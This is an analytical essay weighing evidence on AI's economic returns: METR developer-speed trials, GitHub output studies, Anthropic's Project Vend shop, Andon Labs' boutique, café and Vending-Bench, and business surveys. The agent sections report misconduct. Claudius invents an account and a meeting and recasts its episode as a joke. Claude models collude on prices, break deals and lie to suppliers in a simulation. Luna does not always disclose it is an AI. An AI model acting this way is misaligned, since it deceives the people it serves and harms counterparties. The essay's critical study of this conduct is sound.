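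METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says that its data are "only very weak evidence" for how much more. It bases that conclusion largely on conversations with participants, and acknowledges that after the 2025 trial, people's impressions of their own speed are weak evidence. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrects posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity gain. Skeptics who still cite the 19% slowdown as the current figure are also wrong, because METR's newer data suggest a speedup.

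Developers who turn down paid work on their own projects rather than do it without AI must value the tools a good deal. But they may value them because the tools make the work easier, as some participants in the first trial did, so their refusals don't show that the tools make them faster.

### Newer ways of measuring speed

METR listed several designs that might avoid these problems, including shorter trials with higher pay and trials in which everyone does the same task. It tried one of them in November 2026. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight working hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning AI models. METR randomly assigned each person to work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they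 were about 1.8 times as fast.

This design removes both main sources of bias in the follow-up. Participants can't hold back tasks, because there is only one, and nobody has to work without AI. But the pilot compares two AI models, so it can't answer the original question of whether people work faster with AI than without it, or by how much. It also uses a single task with an easily measured goal, and METR labels it an unpolished note that has had less review than its papers.

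The gap between impressions and measurements has also appeared elsewhere. From August to October 2026, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls, staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

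The two figures measure different things, so the staff were not necessarily wrong by a factor of six. A researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish or for colleagues to decide what to do next. The factor of two is also less certain than a randomized result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the estimate on trust.

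### More code and fewer extra releases

Researchers can avoid asking anyone to work without AI if they study what developers produce in ordinary use. The results depend heavily on what they count. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School, who used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. With agents that edit code alongside the developer, the increases were:

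| Measure | What it counts | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Text written, however useful | 741% |
| Pull requests | Changes that developers propose to a project | 65% |
| Releases | New versions that projects publish | 20% |

The researchers attribute the difference to "human bottlenecks." AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it, test it and decide whether to publish it. In a GitLab survey of 1,528 software professionals that IT Brew also cites, 85% agreed that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and checking it. METR's participants likewise described spending time cleaning up AI-written code.

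Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who appear to have conducted the GitHub study, also estimated gains of up to 180% in coding activity and about 30% in releases, with no corresponding rise in downloads. These percentages differ from those in the table, perhaps because they cover other tools or measures, but both sets of gains shrink between writing code and publishing software.

This pattern makes it risky to infer speed from the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large gain but far less than eightfold. When code becomes easier to write, people write more of it, including code that wouldn't previously have been worth the effort,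 so the extra code is worth less per line.

Releases are closer to what users receive, but they are also an imperfect measure, since a release can contain one small correction or a year of work. A 20% increase would understate the gain if AI lets developers put more into each release, and overstate it if they publish more often because small updates have become easy. The GitHub figures also can't directly contradict METR's first trial, which measured time on fixed tasks, because the GitHub study counted the output of developers who chose their own work. A developer could take 19% longer to fix each familiar bug and still publish more software by taking on jobs that would have been too tedious or unfamiliar to attempt without AI.

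## AI agents that ran shops at a loss

Starting in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, ran experiments in which an AI agent made the decisions for a small business and people mostly carried them out. The first shop lost money. Later versions of it made a profit, but a boutique and a café that Andon Labs opened in 2026 also lost money at first.

### Project Vend

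Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius, gave it some starting money and told it to make a profit. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack.

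The agent could search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Andon Labs also posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

Claudius did some of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee wanted, started taking pre-orders at a customer's suggestion, and refused requests for sensitive items and dangerous instructions.

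After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, other people wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It bought many of them and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Employees also talked it into handing out discount codes and giving some items away, including a tungsten cube.

Claudius gave Anthropic employees a standing 25% discount, which lost money on any item marked up by less than a third. When an employee pointed out that about 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

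Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service and said it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver products. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius sent several emails to Anthropic's security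 team. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day, wrote notes about a meeting with security that never took place, and used the invented meeting to explain its behaviour as a joke. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or why it ended.

In *Project Vend*, Willison filed the experiment under "what could possibly go wrong?" The results fit Marcus's complaint that models are unreliable. They also resemble Mancoridis and colleagues' finding that models can define a concept and then misapply it, since Claudius could explain what was wrong with its discounts but kept giving them.

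Anthropic agreed that it would not hire Claudius, but thought it could fix or reduce many of the failures with better tools and more careful instructions, and that newer models would help too. It blamed the discounts partly on training that makes Claude too willing to agree to requests. It concluded that AI middle managers were plausibly on the horizon, because an AI only has to match human performance at a lower cost. Anthropic sells the model, so it had an interest in finding the faults fixable. But its forecast was specific enough to check, and the company continued the experiment.

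### Phase two

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an update from December, covers the following months. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7, and the shop expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to the offices in New York and London. Anthropic did not train a model specially for shopkeeping. Most of the other changes addressed faults from the first phase:

| Fault in phase one | Change in phase two |
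|---|---|
| Sold stock below cost | The inventory system always shows what the shop paid |
| Quoted prices and delivery times without research | Instructions to check both before replying, and a web browser for doing so |
| Lost track of customers and orders | Customer-records software and reminders |
| Risked ordering goods that nobody would pay for | Payment links, to collect money before ordering |
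| Gave discounts and free items too easily | Better instructions, and a second agent as manager |

Weeks with negative margins largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly results that shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and a profit every week from October. A third agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts, hats and other merchandise to order. Its branded stress balls sold best and earned a margin of more than 40%, but the shop sold its branded hats at a loss of about 50%. Some tungsten cubes became profitable after Andon Labs bought a laser to engrave them.

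The manager, which Anthropic called Seymour Cash, was less useful. After its arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up the whole sale, while a discount gives up only part of it. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite its manager.

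In one message Cash set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, reported $2,649.20 so far, and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. On some nights the two agents stopped discussing business and messaged each other about "eternal transcendence" until staff found them in the morning.

Anthropic points out that Cash and Claudius used the same underlying model and so had many of the same blind spots. Pushkin and Abbé similarly found that asking a model to solve a puzzle repeatedly could not correct an error it always made. Clothius did better, probably because it had a separate job and did not have to supervise a copy of itself.

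Customers could still manipulate the agents. A product engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a fixed price, and Cash drafted one for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price rose, the shop would pay the customer the difference, and if it fell, the customer would pay the shop. A colleague then told the agents that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and Cash cancelled the plan. Many human shopkeepers wouldn't know about that law either, but most would probably have questioned why a vending machine business was speculating on onion prices.

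When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the manager, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a colleague's suggestion. Claudius accepted the claim and announced that the colleague, Mihir, was the actual head of the business. Anthropic's staff had to give the job back to Cash.

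Anthropic's employees eventually tired of these games, so the company invited reporters at The Wall Street Journal to try both versions of the setup in their newsroom. The reporters also got free goods from Claudius, including snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

### Better models or better tools

Skeptics could credit the shop's recovery to its tools rather than the model, as they could with the program that checked the hospital rotas. Anthropic changed both over the same months and says there was no clean break between the two phases, so its results cannot be used to determine how much each contributed.

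The Decoder concludes that structure mattered more than raw intelligence. Anthropic ranks the required procedures among its most effective changes, but it contrasts them with the AI manager, not with the newer models. The dates suggest that the model may have mattered too. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, and concedes that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit despite regular human intervention. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, and the steady profits began in October. But by then the tools had been improving for months, and customers had begun to lose interest in haggling.

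A proper test would run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools, in the same shop with the same customers. This would require a simulation, because a shop in a real office can't repeat the same month.

### The simulated vending machine

Before Project Vend, Andon Labs built a simulation in which an AI agent operates a vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by the company's two founders, Backlund and Petersson, describes the test. The agent does many simple tasks, such as ordering stock and setting prices. The founders wanted to isolate long-term coherence, the ability to pursue a goal sensibly over a long period, because models that excelled on hard exams were still not doing the work of remote employees. They found that performance often deteriorated over long runs.

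Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to Epoch AI, the score is an agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Because of the new obstacles and simpler scoring, balances from the two versions are not directly comparable.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could end the year with roughly $63,000, and Epoch AI notes that even the top models reach only a small fraction of this. The estimate is a calculation, not a record of people playing. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with a June 2026 remark by Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson about the real machine at Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes him as saying he did not think humans could do much better.

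Both statements could be true. An office lunchroom fridge has a limited number of customers, so a competent agent may already be earning close to the maximum, while the simulation may leave more room for clever buying and pricing. Or Petersson, who was speaking at a business conference about his company's product, may have overstated the agent's performance.

A closing balance also gives little information about what went wrong, because an agent that sets its prices too low could finish with the same amount as one that forgets a delivery. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which agents run vending machines at several sites, makes the same criticism of final outcomes in general and also scores separate parts of the job.

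Andon Labs also runs a version in which several agents compete, each with its own machine. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a round from the summer of 2026 in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 shared a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Comparing this with the $63,000 would be misleading, because agents on the same street take customers from each other and may undercut each other's prices.

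The agents soon discussed fixing prices. Sol suggested a minimum price and then sold below it. Claude broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. Claude also tried to become a wholesaler to its rivals. In an earlier round, described in Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won simply by charging less, and Petersson called its behaviour "basically clean". Claude models had lied to suppliers and coordinated prices far more often than other leading models. So the winning balance alone doesn't show whether it came from good business or cheating.

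This behaviour complicates Anthropic's diagnosis of the first shop. Anthropic attributed many of the office agents' problems to training that made them act like a friend who wants to be nice, but later Claude models in the simulation were not nice to their suppliers and competitors. Newer models may pursue a stated goal harder, or people asking for favours may prompt models to be helpful in a way that rival machines do not. Petersson also raises the possibility that the models know they are in an experiment. Running the same model in the office shop and in the simulation, with the same instructions, would help to distinguish these explanations.

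### A boutique and a café

Andon Labs opened a real shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district in April 2026. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a $100,000 budget and told it to make a profit. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made nearly all the decisions about design, stock and hiring. People helped with the lease and permits. Luna hired two workers, but Andon Labs formally employs and pays them so their livelihoods don't depend on the agent.

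Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle and failed to schedule anyone for opening day, though it found a worker at the last minute. It did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted it would make a profit within three months. The founders thought that unlikely but believed the shop could eventually succeed, and said they would switch to better models as those came out.

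The published accounts give little detail. *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article on bzh.life that relays a Bloomberg report from late April, says the shop had lost about $13,000. About a week later, *Sources* reported that Luna had spent that amount on running the store, which is not necessarily the same as a loss. The figure covers only the first few weeks, when any new shop is likely to spend more than it takes in.

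Luna calculated that the shop needs to earn about $500 a day to break even. The rent is $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day. If the $500 is sales, and half of that goes to buying the goods, the remaining $250 would cover only the rent, not the two workers' wages. The $500 must therefore be earnings after the cost of goods, or the calculation must leave out wages.

Profit was not the shop's only purpose. Its store lead told Axios "We're not pushing sales" and said the staff were watching to see what went right and wrong (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Customers have to phone Luna to pay because Andon Labs wants them to experience it, though the technology doesn't require the call. After 13 days, Luna wrote in a post on the shop's website, *On Running a Real Business*, that novelty was bringing in some of the customers. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store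 Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs.

Barmann was writing after Luna fired a worker in August. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, which would get people fired in many shops. Luna had written its own lateness policy but lost track of it and acted only after a reminder.

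Figures for the company's café in Stockholm, which also opened in April, cover a longer period. An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, arranged the electricity and internet, obtained permits and advertised for baristas. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the café took more than $5,700 in sales in its first weeks, but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, concluded from these figures that the agent was driving the café out of business. That conclusion was premature, since much of the money had gone on one-off setup costs.

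In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. Sales had averaged roughly $200 a day in the first weeks. Ten purchases would match that only at $20 each, so sales had probably fallen a good deal, perhaps because the novelty wore off.

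Setup costs can't explain poor trade seven months after opening. But the comparison with token costs is weaker evidence than it seems, because no café that sells fewer than ten coffees a day could afford a human manager either. The figure mostly shows how few customers there are. The profits of the office shops also depend on which costs are counted. Three agents, some of them chatting all night, cost money to run, and Anthropic gives no separate figure for this.

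Mona's most obvious failure was in ordering. It bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and it sometimes missed the bakeries' deadlines, so the baristas had no bread for sandwiches. Andon Labs blames the limited context window, which is the amount of text the model can process at once. Once an old order drops out of that window, Mona no longer takes it into account.

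Agents from different companies show the same weakness. Claudius went back to discounts it had agreed to abolish, and Luna lost track of its own policy. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists sent many requests at once to an Andon Labs agent called Vendo. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo recorded some items as bought when they were not, then ordered everything the night before the conference. This is probably the most useful evidence from the shops for skeptics, because a person who runs a shop for months remembers it without deciding what to write down. Notes, reminders and inventory records seem to have reduced the problem in the office shops, but somebody has to design them.

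### The missing human shopkeeper

Claudius made up a payment account, which proves that a model of that generation could do so in real use. One shop can't show how often such failures occur, and it is even weaker evidence about why the business lost money. A person who had to sell $3 drinks next to free ones, or run a gift shop that costs $7,500 a month, might also have lost money.

The profits are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's shops sold to colleagues who found them entertaining, and people stepped in when the agents were about to break the law or hand over the business. A team of agents and their human supervisors earned the profits, so a fair account would include the supervisors' hours. Luna similarly told Sherwood News that a board of advisers at Andon Labs helped it with certain things.

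Andon Labs could have learned more by giving human managers some of its seven office machines, chosen at random, with the same budget and tools. Seven machines are too few to detect a modest difference, but the comparison would show whether anyone can make money from office vending. People could also run Vending-Bench 2 for the simulated year, which would replace the $63,000 estimate with a range of actual results.

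A few shops are also a very small sample of paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, was designed to measure how much remote work AI can automate. Remote work is a more natural test of what agents can do alone because it doesn't need anyone to restock a fridge or make coffee. Company surveys measure what firms gain when their own staff use AI tools.

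## Studies that found little business return from generative AI

The best-known figure on what companies gain from AI comes from a report that Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), circulated in the summer of 2025. Companies had put $30–40 billion into generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, but *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) reported that 95% of organisations were "getting zero return". On 18 August, Estrada (2025) wrote in Fortune, in *MIT report*, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots, the small trials they run before committing to a tool, were failing, which is a different claim.

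Wiblin (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says the claim contributed to a Nasdaq sell-off and became one of the most widely cited statistics among people who think AI is overhyped. Few journalists could have checked it at the time, because the link to the report led to a form for requesting a copy. Wiblin also found that Fortune described 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, about two to three times the numbers in the report.

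### The funnel behind the 95%

Between January and June 2025 the NANDA team interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They separated general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, from custom tools that a company builds or buys for a particular job, such as reviewing contracts. For each kind they estimated how many organisations had reached each stage:

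| Stage | General chatbots | Custom tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 95% is everyone outside the 5% at the bottom right. But 80% of the organisations never ran a pilot of a custom tool, so they had no pilot that could fail. The failure rate depends on which organisations one counts:

| Organisations counted | Number out of 100 | Successes | Failure rate |
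|---|---|---|---|
| All, for custom tools | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Those that investigated a custom tool | 60 | 5 | 92% |
| Those that piloted a custom tool | 20 | 5 | 75% |
| Those that piloted a general chatbot | 50 | 40 | 20% |

Estrada's headline was about pilots, so the matching failure rate for custom tools is 75%. A 25% success rate is not obviously bad for new software. Fortune's follow-up article, *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), also cites an S&P Global estimate that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots.

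An economist who wants to know how much custom AI tools contribute to the economy today should count all organisations, including those that have none. But that figure can't show that the projects fail, and Challapally and colleagues make the same mistake as the headline when they call 95% the "failure rate for enterprise AI solutions". Elsewhere they use the 5% for three different quantities: the share of pilots that extract millions in value, the share of custom tools that reach production, and the share of large companies that have AI working at scale.

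The report also defines success in two ways. Beside the funnel, a custom tool counts as successful if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and the team assessed the return six months after the pilot. Under the first, stricter definition, a tool that breaks even or makes a modest profit belongs to the 95%, so "zero return" doesn't follow from the data. The report doesn't define success for general chatbots, which may have been held to a lower standard.

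### Objections to the NANDA report

Wiblin thinks the 5% comes from the 52 interviews alone, so it would represent two or three companies. If it was three, the 95% confidence interval for the share of successful organisations is roughly 2% to 16%. Only about ten organisations would have piloted a custom tool, and three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 60%. These figures are partly guesswork, since Challapally and colleagues say only that sample sizes vary by category. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) criticises them for never showing where the 95% comes from, and adds that Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, also questioned the findings.

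Large companies told the researchers that going from a pilot to full use took nine months or longer, so the six-month window would have ended before many of their projects were finished. The researchers admit that the short window may understate success.

Challapally and colleagues also say that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, against 33% for tools that companies built themselves. The overall rate should then be at least 33%, but the report's funnel implies 25%. These figures could rest on a looser definition of deployment. They could also be an error, because a table a few lines later gives almost the same numbers, 66% and 33%, as shares of all deployments. The share of deployed tools that came from outside partners doesn't measure how often such partnerships succeed.

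Critics also objected that the team had a conflict of interest. According to Wiblin, two of its four members were an MIT professor and a postdoctoral researcher working on software frameworks for AI agents, another managed agent products at Microsoft, and the last ran a start-up developing agents. The team concluded that business tools fail because they don't remember or learn, recommended agents that do, and named NANDA's own framework among the solutions. It also warned buyers that they were running out of time to act. The report explains what NANDA builds, so a careful reader could have spotted part of the conflict, but it doesn't mention the outside jobs. These interests don't make the interviews false, but they are a reason to want the underlying data, especially as the researchers had to decide for themselves what counted as a marked effect.

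The most important objection is that the headline leaves out general chatbots. Workers at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, often without their employer's approval. Challapally and colleagues set this aside, arguing that such tools mainly raise individual productivity, not profits. Wiblin replies that a delivery driver with a faster van also improves only his own speed, yet the company should be able to make money from it. That is reasonable, but a company can also fail to use the time saved, and Challapally and colleagues didn't measure whether the companies they surveyed used it.

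### Pay and hours in Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) has much better data on ordinary use. Working with Statistics Denmark, the two economists surveyed people in 11 occupations that chatbots are likely to affect early, including accounting, software development, journalism and teaching. They invited 115,000 workers in late 2024, and about 25,000 replied, from 7,000 workplaces. They linked each reply to official monthly records of that person's earnings, hours and occupation, so they didn't have to rely on anyone's impression of the benefits.

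The method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change among chatbot users) − (change among comparable non-users)

If users' pay had risen by 8% since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and non-users' pay by 7%, the estimated effect would be about 1%. Subtracting the non-users' change removes inflation, general pay rises and anything else that affects both groups. The method assumes that both groups' pay would have changed at the same rate without chatbots.

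Humlum and Vestergaard found average effects on earnings, hours and wages close to zero, and could rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. They also found no effect among daily users, among people who reported large productivity gains, or in any of the 11 occupations studied. If ambitious workers were more likely both to adopt chatbots and to get pay rises, that would bias the estimate upward, so it can't easily explain a result near zero.

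Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also hired, dismissed and paid people much as other workplaces did. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark, as other economists had found in the United States, but it had fallen no more at firms that had adopted chatbots than at other firms. This is evidence against the common explanation that firms were replacing junior staff with AI, at least up to the end of 2024.

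Lack of interest does not explain the null result. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbots and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one on the job and 28% did so daily. In an earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average saving at 3% of working time, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. The study could have detected a matching 3% rise in pay, but not the 1% rise that would have occurred if a third of the gain had reached workers' pay. The result is therefore consistent with chatbots providing a modest benefit that mostly doesn't reach workers as money.

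The Danish study is much weaker evidence about profits. Its records on firms' finances ended in 2022, so it covered only pay, hours and jobs. A firm whose staff produced 3% more for the same wages would have gained a good deal without any change in these. Comparing AI users with non-users would also miss changes that affected everyone in an occupation. If clients began paying all accountants less because of AI, users and non-users would lose equally, and the difference between them would still be zero.

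### What executives report

Surveys of executives address business returns more directly. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked senior managers at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped run three of the four national surveys, and the samples represent their national economies fairly well, unlike a sample recruited at conferences.

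About 69% of the firms used some form of AI, but more than 90% of executives said AI had not changed how many people they employed over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not changed productivity, measured as sales per employee. The average productivity gain over the three years was 0.29%. For the next three years, the executives expected a gain of 1.4% and a 0.7% fall in employment.

These averages are rougher than they look. Executives chose from five categories, and the researchers counted a change of up to 5% as 2.5% and anything larger as 7.5%. For the next three years, 25% of firms expected a small gain and 12% a large one, so the calculation is

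0.25 × 2.5% + 0.12 × 7.5% ≈ 1.5%

and the few firms that expected a loss bring it down to 1.4%. If the firms in the top category really expected gains of 15%, the average would be about 2.3%. The finding that nine in ten firms had seen no change doesn't depend on these assumed values.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American finance executives over almost the same months and got a higher figure. When asked directly, the executives estimated that AI raised labour productivity by 1.8% on average in 2025 alone. The researchers also calculated the gain from the changes in revenue and staff numbers that the same executives attributed to AI, and got only about 0.8% in skilled services such as finance and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services. Their employment findings agree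 with the larger survey's, with executives expecting AI to reduce jobs by less than 0.4% in 2026.

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap between the direct answers and the calculated gains probably arises because extra revenue takes time to arrive and revenue doesn't capture better quality. The executives may also have overestimated AI's benefits, as METR's developers did, since executives who approved an AI budget have more reason to see benefits than the developers had. The executives expected the calculated gains to roughly double in 2026, to more than 2% in skilled services, so if revenue was only delayed, later rounds of the survey should show the increase.

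### McKinsey's nearly unchanged share

McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on using AI, runs a yearly survey that asks whether AI has affected an organisation's operating profit (earnings before interest and taxes). *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) reported that 39% of respondents to the June and July 2025 survey saw some effect, and most of those put it below 5% of profit. A year later, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reported 37% and called it about the same share. With well over a thousand respondents each time, a two-point fall could be due to chance.

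Over the same year, the share of organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. Skeptics can reasonably find this discouraging, but ITPro reported the same 37% under the headline *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises*.

The lack of growth is weaker evidence about agents than it seems. Agent use grew only at large organisations, which made up a little over a third of the 2026 respondents whose size McKinsey reports. It stayed at about 22% at smaller ones. Even if every large organisation that had newly scaled up agents had also reported a profit effect for the first time, the overall share reporting one would have risen by only about five points. Many of them had probably reported an effect already, so the expected rise is smaller and would be hard to see in a survey of this size.

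A yes-or-no question about profit also doesn't measure growth among firms that already benefit. McKinsey's figures partly address this by counting "high performers", respondents who attribute at least 5% of profit to AI and call its impact significant. Their share of all respondents stayed at about 6%, so there is no sign that high performers became more common either.

The surveys differ enormously in how many firms they find benefiting. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can’t Trust Most AI Studies*, contrasts the NANDA figure with a report from Wharton, published ten weeks later, in which 75% of enterprises had a positive return. Most of the disagreement is about what counts:

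| Survey | What counted as a benefit | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Challapally and colleagues | Marked and sustained effect from a custom tool | 5% of all organisations |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Any change in sales per employee over three years | About 11% of firms |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Any contribution to operating profit | 37% of respondents |
| Wharton, as cited by Romero | A positive return on generative AI | 75% of enterprises |

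The samples differ too. McKinsey's respondents chose to answer a consultancy's survey about AI, and nearly nine in ten worked at organisations that used it regularly, compared with 69% of the firms in the central-bank surveys. I give most weight to Yotzov and colleagues because their sample is large and representative and they have no product to sell.

### Whether returns are only late

Economists who expect larger gains later have a well-known precedent. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but productivity growth in the United States sped up in the 1990s. The usual explanation, called the productivity J-curve, is that firms must train people, rewrite procedures and connect old systems to new ones before they benefit from a general-purpose technology. This work takes staff time immediately, the output comes later,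 and accountants don't record a better procedure as an asset. Measured productivity therefore stalls or dips before it climbs.

Humlum and Vestergaard believe Denmark is early in such a curve. Employers there had paid for training and chatbots, and about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with such initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as writing policies for using AI or checking its output.

Flat early returns can't confirm the J-curve theory, because a disappointing technology would produce much the same results. Firms would still spend money on training and take on the unwelcome new task of checking the AI's mistakes. If the theory is right, firms that adopted early and reorganised should pull ahead of similar firms that didn't. In Denmark, they had not done so on pay or employment by the end of 2024. Yotzov and colleagues found that British firms with faster productivity growth in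 2025 were more likely to use AI, but successful firms also have more money to spend on experiments, which could explain the correlation.

McKinsey's finding that most high performers redesign their workflows has a similar weakness. McKinsey defines high performers by their results. Well-managed companies may both redesign their work and earn more from any new technology, so a firm that copied the redesign might not get the same profits.

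Skeptics can also object that the argument sets no time limit. According to Baslandze and colleagues, economists were already using it in 2017 to explain why AI had not appeared in productivity statistics. That was an older kind of AI, so the wait for returns from chatbots arguably began in late 2022, but at some point a lack of returns would have to count as failure. The executives' forecast of 1.4% can be checked around the end of 2028, when its three-year period ends, and Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year.

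The forecast may be too optimistic. Yotzov and colleagues show that the executives on their panels predict their own sales and staff numbers well a year ahead, but predictions about AI have been less accurate. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only about half that share reported a reduction when the year was over. Even if the forecast is right, a gain of 1.4% over three years is less than half a percent a year. That would be welcome in economies with weak growth, but it is far from the transformation that AI companies have described.

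### Whether workers or customers get the gains

Low profits could also mean that the benefit goes to someone else, such as workers who keep the time they save. In Denmark, however, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks in their job, and their recorded hours didn't fall. They may have overstated how much of that time they spent working, and recorded hours don't show whether they worked more slowly. Workers did not receive the gain as higher pay, with one exception. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. These job changers were too few to affect the average, and people who take up new tools may also be more likely to look for better jobs.

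The gains more plausibly go to customers. If every accounting firm can prepare a tax return in less time, competition will push prices down until profits are back where they started. Marcus expects something similar among companies that sell AI, and it could also happen to companies that buy it. Customers would benefit, but companies' answers about operating profit would not show it.

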